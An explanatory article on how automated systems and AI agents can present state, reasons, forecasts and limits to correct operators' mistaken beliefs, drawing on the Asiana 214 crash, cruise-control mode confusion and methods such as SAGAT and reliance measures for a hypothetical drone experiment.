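# How AI systems should present outputs and explanations to correct an operator's misunderstanding

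## What does it mean for an operator to misunderstand an automated system?

Many machines now do work that people once did by hand, while a person stays responsible for the result. Pilots supervise autopilots, drivers supervise cars that keep their own speed and distance, remote crews supervise drones, and office workers supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The operator is the person who supervises or works with such a system and can intervene. Operators act on what they believe the system is doing, so if they are wrong, they may intervene too late or in the wrong way, even when all the equipment works. Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation, where investigators can often reconstruct a misunderstanding second by second.

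### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul in clear weather struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, NTSB investigator Roger Cox stressed that the automation worked as its designers intended and that the crew misunderstood it.

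The autopilot steers and raises or lowers the nose, while the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them in airline flights on the 777, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), a retelling of the NTSB's findings. An instructor captain on his first flight as an instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from the jump seat. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves. They let the aircraft drift high, and it crossed the last published checkpoint before the runway about 450 feet above the intended height.

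The pilot flying then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the altitude the aircraft would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, wanting to descend quickly, he selected "flight level change", a mode in which the autopilot and autothrottle take the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose came up. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the word HOLD appear in green on the flight mode annunciator, the part of the cockpit display that names the active modes.

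The crew then nearly undid the error by accident. Following an informal habit at the airline, they switched off the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, and switched one back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the board's public meeting, shows that the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

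At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly the target, and the lights beside the runway showed the aircraft only slightly high. Neither reading would stay near its correct value, because the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The speed kept falling. When the runway lights had all turned red, which meant the aircraft was far too low, the instructor said "It's low", and the pilot flying pulled back on the control column, which slowed the aircraft further. A warning came on at 120 knots. At about 110 knots, less than 100 feet up, the instructor called "speed" and pushed the levers forward, but it was too late for the aircraft to climb away. By Cox's count, 28 seconds had passed since the speed first dropped below the target.

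Boeing and Asiana disagreed over who was at fault. Boeing said that "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, had alerted the crew (AINonline, 2014). Asiana replied that the autothrottle's design had misled the pilots, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). The NTSB included the crew's handling and monitoring in its probable cause, and listed the autoflight system's complexity and its inadequate description in manuals and training as contributing factors. Both companies had a point, because the airspeed was displayed throughout, but a pilot who is sure that automation is controlling the airspeed has little reason to check it.

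### Mental models, situation awareness and modes

A mental model is what the operator believes about how the system works, what it is doing and what it will do next. The pilot flying told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. The NTSB called this a faulty mental model. Investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots and instructors. FlightGlobal reported that a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot flying an aircraft with a similar autothrottle had not understood the feature either.

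Situation awareness covers the world as well as the machine. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. On flight 214, the relevant facts were the word HOLD, the idle thrust levers and the falling airspeed. The crew needed to understand from these that neither they nor the automation was controlling speed, and to project that the aircraft would soon be too slow to climb away. Endsley's SAGAT test measures each level separately by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator.

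The higher levels also influence the lower ones. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, told an aviation safety conference that pilots' expectations guide where they look. According to AeroSafety World's report of his talk, the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Because of their mental model, they did not think airspeed needed checking. The tactile cue did not help much either. The pilot flying had not trimmed the aircraft, so he was already pulling on the column with 15 or 20 pounds of force, and the few extra pounds needed as the speed fell were hard to feel.

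A mode is a system state with its own set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Designers create modes partly to spare the operator detail. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) describes a mode as a cluster of internal states that the interface presents as one. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a set distance behind the car in front. The typical system has two waiting states, "armed" and "cancelled". When the system is armed, the driver starts speed control with the "set" button. An interruption puts the system in the cancelled state, and the driver returns to the earlier speed with "resume". Drivers often confuse the two states, and some manufacturers show both as a single "standby" mode.

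Mode confusion means that the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Eom and Lee trace it to three sources: a wrong mental model, needlessly complex automation, and a poor display of the system's state. All three were present on flight 214. Operators are especially likely to miss mode changes they did not command. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* summarises years of cockpit research in which pilots overlooked changes caused by sensor input, links between subsystems or rules that designers had built in. The switch to HOLD was a borderline case, because the pilot triggered it himself without realising that he was giving a command.

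People who watch a machine do a task also tend to gradually lose track of its state and need more time when they must take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. After the crash, none of the three pilots could remember where the thrust levers had been in the last minutes of the approach. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and Bramble noted that the mental skill of judging a descent fades when precise guidance makes it unnecessary. The pilot flying was working hard to control the flight path by hand and was out of the loop only for speed, the one task he thought he had delegated.

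### Four mismatches, and what would correct each

The pilot flying was wrong about several things at once, and no single message would have corrected them all. Operators' misunderstandings can be sorted by which question the operator would answer wrongly: what the system is doing now, why it is doing that, what it will do next, or what it can do.

The pilot misunderstood the system's current state when he thought the autothrottle was keeping the speed at 137 knots. A display can correct this kind of misunderstanding by stating that state plainly, in terms of the operator's task. The cockpit display showed it as the single word HOLD, but a pilot who is unsure of the autothrottle's logic cannot tell from that word whether the speed or the lever position stays fixed. "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would be less ambiguous.

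A few seconds earlier, the pilot could see and feel the aircraft start to climb, but he didn't know why. It was climbing because he had selected an altitude of 3,000 feet, which Bramble thought he had apparently forgotten. The useful information in this case is the input that causes the behaviour, here a selected altitude above the aircraft. With that information, he could have corrected the setting instead of fighting the levers.

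An operator can understand what a system is doing and why, yet still be wrong about what it will do next. Suppose a driver has adaptive cruise control set to 110 km/h and is following a lorry at 80. She knows that the car is keeping its distance, and why. When the lorry turns off, the car accelerates towards 110 on a wet slip road. To be prepared for this, she needed a conditional forecast that the car would speed up to 110 when the lane ahead was clear.

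The last mismatch concerns what the system can do. The 777's autothrottle has a protective feature that pilots call "wake-up". If the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second, a disconnected autothrottle switches itself on and restores the speed. Informa Markets reports that the trainee captain had seen this in the simulator and was "astonished" by it. But the feature does not work in HOLD, so a disconnected autothrottle protects the aircraft better than one that is connected but dormant. The simulator session had not taught him this exception. An operator with this kind of misunderstanding needs to be told the system's limits, both in training and at the moment they apply. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require training that demonstrates when the autothrottle gives no protection at low speed.

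Sometimes it is better to change the machine so that the operator's belief becomes true, and use information to address the complexity that remains. Cox said in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that the autothrottle would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact if its wake-up feature had worked in HOLD, which might have prevented the accident. In a driving simulator study, Eom and Lee found that simplifying the cruise control's logic gave a safer and more acceptable interface than adding modes to the display.

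Operators can get information about a system through transparency or explanations. Transparency is the degree to which the interface continuously shows the system's state, reasons, predictions and limits. An explanation is a message that gives the reason for a particular output or action, whether the system offers it or the operator asks for it. Sarter argues that automated systems can act on their own but lack human colleagues' skill at judging when and how to share what they are doing. Researchers who take that view use the term "human-machine teaming" for designing and testing the person and the system as a pair that shares a task.

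### Silent mismatches and automation surprises

Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the standard treatment of automation surprise in 1997. It is the moment when the operator notices that the system has not behaved as expected. The operator's misunderstanding begins earlier, sometimes much earlier, and goes unnoticed until that moment.

On Flight 214, a surprise led directly to a silent mismatch. The unexpected climb surprised the pilot and immediately got his full attention. His reaction caused the switch to HOLD, and that mismatch stayed silent while the levers sat at idle for 70 seconds. Operators need different help in the two conditions. An operator in a silent mismatch has no reason to ask a question, so something has to interrupt them, because an explanation given only on request will never arrive. A surprised operator is already looking at the problem and needs to know why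 it happened, so another alarm would only add noise.

The division is not exact, because an alert without an explanation turns a silent mismatch into a surprise, and the operator then needs time to work out the cause. The low-airspeed warning on flight 214 was designed for cruising flight, where a crew has height to spare, and on approach it left the pilots a few seconds. An alert needs to include more of the explanation when the operator has less time.

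Even a timely message may fail, and a model of surprise by Annemarie Landman and colleagues helps explain why. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes the model. It separates startle, a fast bodily reflex to something sudden and intense such as a bang, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. A person interprets events through an active frame, a structure of knowledge that guides where they look and how they interpret what they find. Observations that agree with the frame strengthen it. When observations disagree with it beyond a certain threshold, the person is surprised and has to find a better frame, which is slow and deliberate work. Startle and surprise can both cause stress, which impairs this work, so a stressed person is inclined to seize on a frame that comes easily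 to mind and partly fits the facts. Someone who loses the old frame and finds no new one may be unable to make sense of the situation at all.

Two exchanges in the cockpit fit this pattern. At about 1,300 feet, with HOLD already active, the instructor said "speed". The pilot flying answered with the target speed and dialled 137 knots into the control panel, a setting that no longer moved the thrust levers. Later the instructor said "It's low", which may have referred to the airspeed or the height. The pilot flying, who believed the autothrottle was controlling speed, apparently took it to mean height and raised the nose. In both cases the pilot interpreted a correct warning in a way that fit the mistaken belief, so the warning didn't correct it. A correction that directly contradicts the false belief, such as "autothrottle is not holding speed", is harder to misinterpret in this way than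 one or two words that are consistent with it.

This reading of the accident is an inference from recordings and interviews, and the experiments only partly support the model. Diarra and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 18 pilots heard a fire bell and a loud bang before a decision to abandon a landing. About a third then performed worse, some of them starting the climb late. In another study, 22 pilots faced an engine failure, and 45.5 percent of those without forewarning crashed or tried to land on water, while nobody who expected the failure crashed. These results show that unexpected events impair performance, but they do not show which frame the pilots had settled on, the part of the account that matters most for wording a correction.

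### When the operator is right and the system is wrong

When an operator and an automated system disagree, the system may be the one that is wrong. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed short of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after a faulty radio altimeter gave a false height and the autothrottle closed the thrust levers as if for touchdown. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, classed the accident as an automation surprise and examined the crew's "buggy mental models". Yet the pilots had good reason to think they were nowhere near the ground. A message that only justified the autothrottle's action would have pushed them towards the error, whereas showing the height the autothrottle was using would have let them see that the machine was wrong.

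The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The most common failure is over-reliance, or accepting an output that is wrong, and a better mental model does not reliably prevent it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes made suggestions containing deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Some participants watched a short video on how to use the assistant, while for others the video also explained how it worked. The researchers predicted that the second group would catch more of the mistakes. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but its letters contained more grammatical errors, and its members tended to accept a larger share of the faulty suggestions. The researchers suspect that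 understanding the system made participants too confident. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the difference was in the opposite direction in their eight-person pilot study.

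## How do researchers test whether a misunderstanding has been cleared up?

In the cover-letter experiment, participants who understood the assistant better did not catch more of its mistakes, so a test has to measure what operators believe separately from what they do. It also needs a moment when a false belief would lead to a visible mistake. Such moments are rare in ordinary work, so researchers usually create them in a simulator.

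### Task analysis, simulator and planned failure

A human-machine teaming experiment usually starts with a task analysis, in which researchers work out what decisions the operator must make and what information each one requires. Cognitive task analysis focuses on what makes a decision hard and how experienced operators cope with it. A coalition of small research firms worked on one such method, Integrated Cognitive Analyses for Human-Machine Teaming (ICA-HMT), in the US Army's Optimally Crewed Vehicle programme. The programme was part of the Army's preparation for a new generation of helicopters.

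Members of that coalition later used existing task analyses to plan how the Army could test decision aids for pilots. In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) listed the mental demands they expected pilots to face and tied them to five functions: making sense of a situation, directing attention, managing workload, planning, and communicating with others. An evaluator can then choose measures that match the purpose of the aid. For example, if an aid is meant to help pilots make sense of a route change, a faster reaction time would not show that it works. Roth and colleagues advise evaluators to settle their questions first, then design the study, write the scenarios and pick several complementary measures. They recommend including "edge cases" in the scenarios, which are unusual situations that push the technology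 or the person near their limits.

The automated system in the simulator can be real software or a script. Real software makes authentic errors, but rarely when researchers need them, whereas a script produces the same error at the same time for every participant. Researchers can also use a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the machine.

*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes an experiment at Arizona State University. Forty-four students formed 22 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer, who had to photograph 11 or 12 targets per mission from a simulated drone. A trained colleague of the researchers played the third team member, the pilot, from another room, but the students were told that the pilot was a synthetic agent. The colleague used the agent's limited language and, like the agent, never confirmed understanding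 a message. The team could communicate only by text message. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions, in two sessions one to two weeks apart.

The first mission ran normally, and the researchers introduced two failures into each later mission. Automation failures removed information from a display, such as the pilot's airspeed and altitude, so a teammate who could still see the information needed to send it. In the autonomy failures, the pilot misunderstood all or part of the instructions for a target, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. Teammates could correct this by repeating the instructions or ordering the pilot back. In the last mission, the pilot also flew towards enemy territory after a simulated cyber-attack, and the team had to report this to an intelligence contact, played by another experimenter.

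Lematta sorted the 19 teams with usable data into three groups by performance. The best group overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission and the weakest 1.1, though part of that gap follows from sorting the teams this way. Lematta mainly wanted to know whether better teams tried more new kinds of message. The best teams sent about 46 such messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36, so trying new messages did not simply go with success. The average number of these messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the tenth. Every team met the failures in the same order, so practice could explain the fall, but not the later rise when the cyber-attack came.

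Researchers can count how many failures a team recovers from, but the count doesn't show what the team's members believed. For example, a navigator may repeat an instruction because she has realised that the pilot misread it, or because repeating things has worked before. To tell these apart, researchers have to design the failure so that people with different beliefs would answer or act differently.

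### An example: the drone that changes its route

Suppose researchers want to know whether explaining why a drone changed its route corrects an operator's mistaken belief about the change. The operator supervises the drone as it inspects a power line, and can accept the new route, restore the old one or bring the drone home. The task analysis shows that operators need to know where the drone is heading, why it left the planned route, when it will return and whether its battery will last.

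Researchers can infer why an operator thinks a drone changed course from the operator's prediction of what it will do next. In one example, a drone turns away from a power line six minutes into its flight because it has received a notice that the airspace ahead is closed for a rescue helicopter. The operator has not seen the notice, but their weather map shows rain near the route, which is a plausible but false explanation for the turn. An operator who thinks the rain caused the turn will expect the drone to return in two minutes, when the rain passes, while one who knows about the closure will expect it to stay away for ten.

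Four groups of operators fly the same scenarios, each with a different interface:

- **Route only:** the map shows the new route.
- **Notice:** a written message adds that the route has changed.
- **Written reason:** the message reads "Avoiding closed airspace until 14:20".
- **Spoken reason:** a voice speaks those same words at the same moment.

A message interrupts both the operators who get the notice and those who get the written reason, so a difference between the two groups comes from the reason. Comparing the written reason with the spoken one isolates the effect of speech.

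One minute after the turn, the simulation freezes and the screen goes blank. The operators are asked where the drone is relative to the power line, why it turned, and what it will do when the rain has passed. Other freezes come at random times, so operators can't take a freeze as a sign that something has happened. Half the flights have no freezes, because a question about the turn might make operators think about something they would otherwise have ignored.

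On some later flights the drone is wrong because it has an outdated notice of a closure that has ended early. The operator can discover this by opening a list of current notices. The detour would use up the battery the drone needs for the last inspection, so the operator should restore the original route. Without these flights, an interface that led operators to accept every change would get a perfect score. The researchers analyse the first faulty flight separately because operators who have met one fault expect another, and the pilots in the engine-failure study coped far better when they expected the emergency.

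### Questions with right answers

The freeze in this example follows SAGAT, in which researchers compare each answer with the true state of the simulation. Good questions are based on the task analysis. In *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers' team situational awareness*, a trial of a resuscitation app, a panel of senior emergency physicians, nurses and a statistician adapted questions to the team's goals. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that each question should concern only what matters to the operator and have a clearly right or wrong answer.

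SAGAT measures what operators can report without looking at the display. It misses information they don't memorize because they can check it there, and it is hard to use outside a simulator because researchers can't freeze real traffic.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks questions one at a time without freezing the task or hiding the display, and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. A fast answer suggests that the operator already knew it or knew where to look. However, operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when they are most likely to lose track of the situation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such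 an effect for SAGAT. Other reviews in the same synthesis found SAGAT intrusive.

The most direct test of an operator's mental model is to ask them to predict the system's next action, because a wrong model should give a wrong prediction. But some correct predictions are lucky guesses. If the drone has three possible actions, guessing gives the right answer a third of the time, so researchers should compare the score with that rate. An operator can also be right for the wrong reason, for instance by remembering that the drone stayed away for ten minutes last time. Researchers should therefore vary the length of the closure and ask operators to explain their predictions.

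### Ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own awareness after the task. It is easy to use and does not interrupt the task, but operators do not know when they hold a false belief. The pilot flying on flight 214 might well have rated his awareness of the airspeed as good until the last half-minute. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues discuss found no significant correlation between SART and question-based measures. SART scores did correlate with workload, and self-rated awareness in general correlated with confidence. People who have just succeeded at a task may also rate their awareness higher than it was.

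Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the drone experiment, it would show whether a spoken reason took more effort than a written one. A low score could mean either that the work became easier or that the operator stopped checking.

Trust scales have a similar weakness because they measure how much an operator trusts the system, not whether the system deserves it. To measure calibrated trust, researchers need ratings from both flights where the drone is reliable and flights where it isn't. If an interface raises trust equally in both cases, it has made the drone more persuasive without helping the operator tell good route changes from bad ones.

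### Detecting failures and relying on the system

Detection time runs from the first visible sign of a failure to the operator's first action that makes sense only if they have noticed it. Correction time continues until the situation is safe. Some operators never notice the failure, and leaving them out would make detection with a poor interface look faster than it is, so researchers should report how many operators missed the failure as well as how long the others took. Operators can also correct a failure by luck, as the crew of flight 214 nearly did when they switched the flight directors, and researchers who record only the outcome would count a lucky correction as a success.

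Eye tracking shows whether an operator looked at the relevant part of the display, but not whether they understood it. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two measures of brain activity as ways to track awareness without freezing the task. Physiological measures also respond to workload and stress, so a change in the signal alone does not show that the operator has understood something.

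Testing reliance requires a different procedure. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, participants first answered a question alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The drone experiment can copy this if the drone proposes a route change before making it. The operator first chooses whether to keep or change the route, then sees the drone's choice and makes a final decision. Because there are only two options, exactly one of them is right whenever the operator and the drone disagree.

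Appropriate reliance then has two parts, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives these formulas:

- **Relative self-reliance** = times the operator held firm ÷ all cases in which the operator was first right and the system wrong.
- **Relative AI reliance** = times the operator switched ÷ all cases in which the operator was first wrong and the system right.

The invented figures below compare a plain reason with a more insistent wording, over 200 decisions each. The operator and the drone initially disagree in 90 of them, and no operator changes their mind when the two agree.

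| Measure | Plain reason | Insistent wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Held firm when first right and the drone was wrong | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Switched when first wrong and the drone was right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Final decision matched the drone's | 162 of 200 (81%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Final decision right, after a disagreement | 68 of 90 (76%) | 58 of 90 (64%) |

The insistent wording produces more agreement and worse decisions than the plain reason. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. That ratio is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, for the plain reason and 96 ÷ 75, or about 1.3, for the insistent wording. A ratio of 1 would mean people followed good and bad advice equally often.

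It is useful to report how often people correctly use good recommendations separately from how often they correctly reject bad ones, because a single accuracy figure can hide a difference between the two. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), Mercado and colleagues found that adding information about uncertainty to an agent's recommendations raised correct use by 2 percent and correct rejection by 14 percent.

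These measures leave out cases in which the operator and the system make the same mistake from the start, which may be the most dangerous ones. Asking for a first decision also changes the job, because operators who commit to an answer think about the problem more than those who only watch. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) concludes that research on whether such measures are valid across different fields is still limited.

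### The dispute over SAGAT

Bogg (2022), in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, used SAGAT in three simulator experiments on speech in air and drone traffic control and came to doubt that it measures situation awareness. Participants' decisions changed when the system spoke, but their SAGAT scores changed only in the experiment where they also had to speak to the system.

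The scores were also very low. In the first experiment, the best average was about two correct answers out of 21 to 25 questions, although participants had practised with the same questions. In the second, they answered 4 to 33 percent of the recall questions correctly, compared with the 48 to 71 percent that Endsley and Kaber reported in 1999 for the same simulated task. When Bogg asked participants to recognise which picture matched the screen before the freeze, they were right 84 to 86 percent of the time. He inferred that much of what they knew was implicit, meaning that they could use it but not put it into words. The recognition scores did not differ between interfaces either, so they could not explain the changed decisions.

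Interviews suggested another reason. Two-thirds of the 24 participants in the first experiment said they had focused on how targets moved relative to one another, while SAGAT's questions covered details such as colour, size and exact speed. A third had given up trying to memorise those details, and one silently recited a target's numbers to have an answer ready. Bogg argues that SAGAT tests whether operators know what the examiner thinks they should know. He cites an army headquarters study in which the commander scored lower than his staff on tactical details, but the researchers did not ask whether he needed those details for his job. Bogg concludes that decisions are a better guide to awareness, though he accepts that his own evidence against SAGAT is limited.

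Moens and colleagues reject performance as a substitute for measuring awareness, because it can improve for reasons unrelated to awareness. This objection applies to Bogg's first and third experiments, in which the system sometimes recommended what to do. A participant who follows a good recommendation makes a better decision without understanding the situation any better. Other research suggests that awareness and performance are only loosely related. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found a curved relationship, in which performance did not rise steadily with awareness.

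Moens and colleagues recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as the best current practice. They report that it detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) did so in 64 percent. They also report no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the suspicion that SAGAT merely tests memory.

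Much of this defence rests on work by SAGAT's inventor, Endsley, including her 2021 paper *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised her synthesis for using statistical significance to score and select the published links between awareness and performance, which makes those links look stronger than they are. The detection rates may also be inflated, because studies in which SAGAT detected nothing are less likely to be published.

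Bogg's results are better evidence that researchers should choose SAGAT questions carefully than that they should replace SAGAT with measures of decisions. When participants can answer only two of more than twenty questions, their scores can barely fall any further, so it is hard to detect that one interface is worse than another. Questions about colour also don't test whether someone has understood a threat. The drone experiment avoids part of this problem by asking about the one belief that the message should correct and comparing the answer with what the operator does on a flight where the drone is wrong.

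### Faults that make a result hard to interpret

Many experiments on speech change the content of a message along with its modality, the channel that carries it. If a talking system gives reasons and a silent one shows only a map, an improvement could come from the voice or from the reasons. Bogg limited his spoken messages to information already on the display. That made the comparison fairer, but it also ruled out one likely benefit of speech, telling operators something they cannot see. Speech and text still differ when the words are the same, because text stays on the screen and speech disappears. Researchers can deal with this by removing the text after a few seconds in some trials, or by letting operators replay the speech.

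Studies often test novices instead of professionals. Lematta's participants were students, and most of Bogg's came from Coventry University and had no aviation background, which he thinks may have made them rely more on the system's advice. Novices also have few old beliefs to correct, so a message that teaches them something new may not change a firm belief like the trainee captain's about the autothrottle. Bogg's scenarios also lasted only ten minutes and were unrealistically busy, whereas much supervision involves long periods when nothing happens.

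Studies with small samples can miss real effects. To compensate, Lematta accepted results with a p-value below 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. At Lematta's threshold, about one in ten comparisons between identical groups would come out positive by chance. The difference in new messages between the three groups of teams had a p-value of 0.053, so it would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

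Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Bakdash and colleagues point out that selecting results by significance inflates estimated effects in single experiments as well as in reviews. Suppose a spoken reason improves predictions by 5 percentage points, but the sample is so small that only a gain of at least 20 points would be significant. Any significant gain will then be at least four times the true gain.

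Researchers sometimes hide a small sample by counting every decision as if it came from a different person. If 24 operators fly ten flights each, the experiment yields 240 decisions, but a careless operator is likely to be careless on all ten. When each operator uses only one interface, a standard formula gives the number of independent decisions to which the data are equivalent:

effective number = total decisions ÷ (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation)

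If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.5, the 240 decisions carry only as much information as about 44 independent ones (240 ÷ 5.5). That leaves 11 for each of the four interfaces in the drone experiment, far too few to detect a modest difference. Researchers can avoid the error by calculating one score per operator, or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between operators. The same reasoning applies to studies of teams, so Lematta analysed 19 teams rather than 38 individuals. Adding flights makes each operator's score more precise, but researchers have to add operators to learn whether the result holds for other people.

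## How can a display show what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next?

An operator who looks away can miss a message about a drone's change of route. Information that stays on the display can still correct the operator's false belief minutes later. But the display has to include the specific fact the operator has wrong, and a screen full of accurate data may omit it.

### Three levels of information

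In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model for choosing what to show about an "agent", an automated system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot that plans its route. The model uses the three-part structure of Endsley's account of situation awareness but applies it to the agent instead of the whole situation. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers the outcome the agent predicts, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

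A display for the power-line drone could add these levels one at a time. Suppose it is 14:10 and the drone has just turned away from a closed block of airspace.

| Level | What the display adds | False belief it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and goals | The old route in grey, the new one in blue, and "Detour, then resume at pylon 31" | "It has given up the inspection" |
| 2. Reasoning | A shaded block across the old route, marked "Airspace closed until 14:20, notice issued 14:08" | "It is avoiding the rain" |
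| 3. Projection | A dotted track marked "Back at the line 14:21–14:25, battery at landing 18–26%" | "It will come back when the rain passes" |

The map with the two routes does not correct the belief about rain, because a drone avoiding rain would follow a similar line. The shaded block contradicts that belief. An operator who sees the block can also work out that the drone will stay away until 14:20, so the reasoning level already provides part of the projection. The projection level adds what the operator could not easily calculate, such as the battery charge at landing. Showing that charge as a range also helps. If the drone must land with at least 20 percent, a forecast of "22 percent" looks safe, while "18 to 26 percent" shows that the drone may have to skip the last pylon.

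When the drone is wrong, showing its reasoning is more useful than showing its forecast. If the closure has ended early and the drone is relying on an outdated notice, the forecast still looks precise because the drone calculated it from that notice. But the operator can check the notice's time of issue, which is displayed on the shaded block.

Chen and colleagues do not think each level of transparency has to build on the one below, the way each level of awareness does in Endsley's account. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

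The model has no separate level for what the agent can and cannot do. An operator could see everything in the table and still believe that the drone detects other aircraft, when it only follows notices. Chen and colleagues do mention this kind of knowledge, giving the example of a vehicle that is unreliable on certain terrain. The drone's display could permanently show a line such as "Does not detect other aircraft", but people easily stop noticing a line that never changes. Showing a limit only when it is about to matter is harder, because the system has to recognise that it is approaching one.

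Chen and colleagues expected transparency to lower trust when it reveals that an agent is unreliable. They also expected the extra information to increase workload, though they thought the agent could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator.

### Checking a mode display on paper

The transparency model helps a designer list what to show, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a finished display shows enough. Degani and Heymann developed such a test for mode displays in the 2000s. As Eom and Lee describe it, the designer specifies how the machine behaves, what the operator has to do, what the display shows, and how a user would understand the machine from that display. The designer then runs a model of the machine alongside a model of the user, gives both the same events, and looks for points where the two models diverge.

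For example, a simplified adaptive cruise control can be off, waiting (switched on but not controlling the car) or active. Its only indicator is a lamp that reads "on" in both the waiting and active states. The driver needs to know whether the system will brake if the car in front slows down. It will do so only when active, but a driver who relies on the lamp will expect it to brake whenever the lamp is lit.

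| Event | Machine | Lamp | Driver's belief | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey starts | Off | Dark | I have to brake | Yes |
| Driver presses main button | Waiting | On | The car will brake | **No** |
| Driver presses "set" | Active | On | The car will brake | Yes |
| Driver taps the brake | Waiting | On | The car will brake | **No** |
| Driver presses "set" | Active | On | The car will brake | Yes |
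| Dirt blocks the radar | Waiting | On | The car will brake | **No** |

The two models differ at three points, and at each one nobody would brake. Better training would prevent two of these errors. A driver who knows that "on" covers two states can tell from her last action which one applies. The system is waiting after she presses the main button or the brake, and active after she presses "set". The third error occurs when the radar gets dirty. The system then changes state without any action by the driver, and the lamp looks the same as before, so even a driver who knows the rules cannot tell whether she or the system has to brake. The check finds this gap without a test drive. A designer can do it by hand for three states, and for larger systems software can search through the possible sequences of events.

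A lamp that reads either "ready" or "active" would remove all three errors, but "ready" would hide the difference between the armed and cancelled states of a typical cruise control. Eom and Lee therefore require that each button always lead to the same next mode from a given displayed mode. "Ready" breaks this rule because "resume" starts speed control from the cancelled state but does nothing in the armed state. A driver who presses it in the armed state may think that cruise control is active, but her car will not slow down when another car cuts in.

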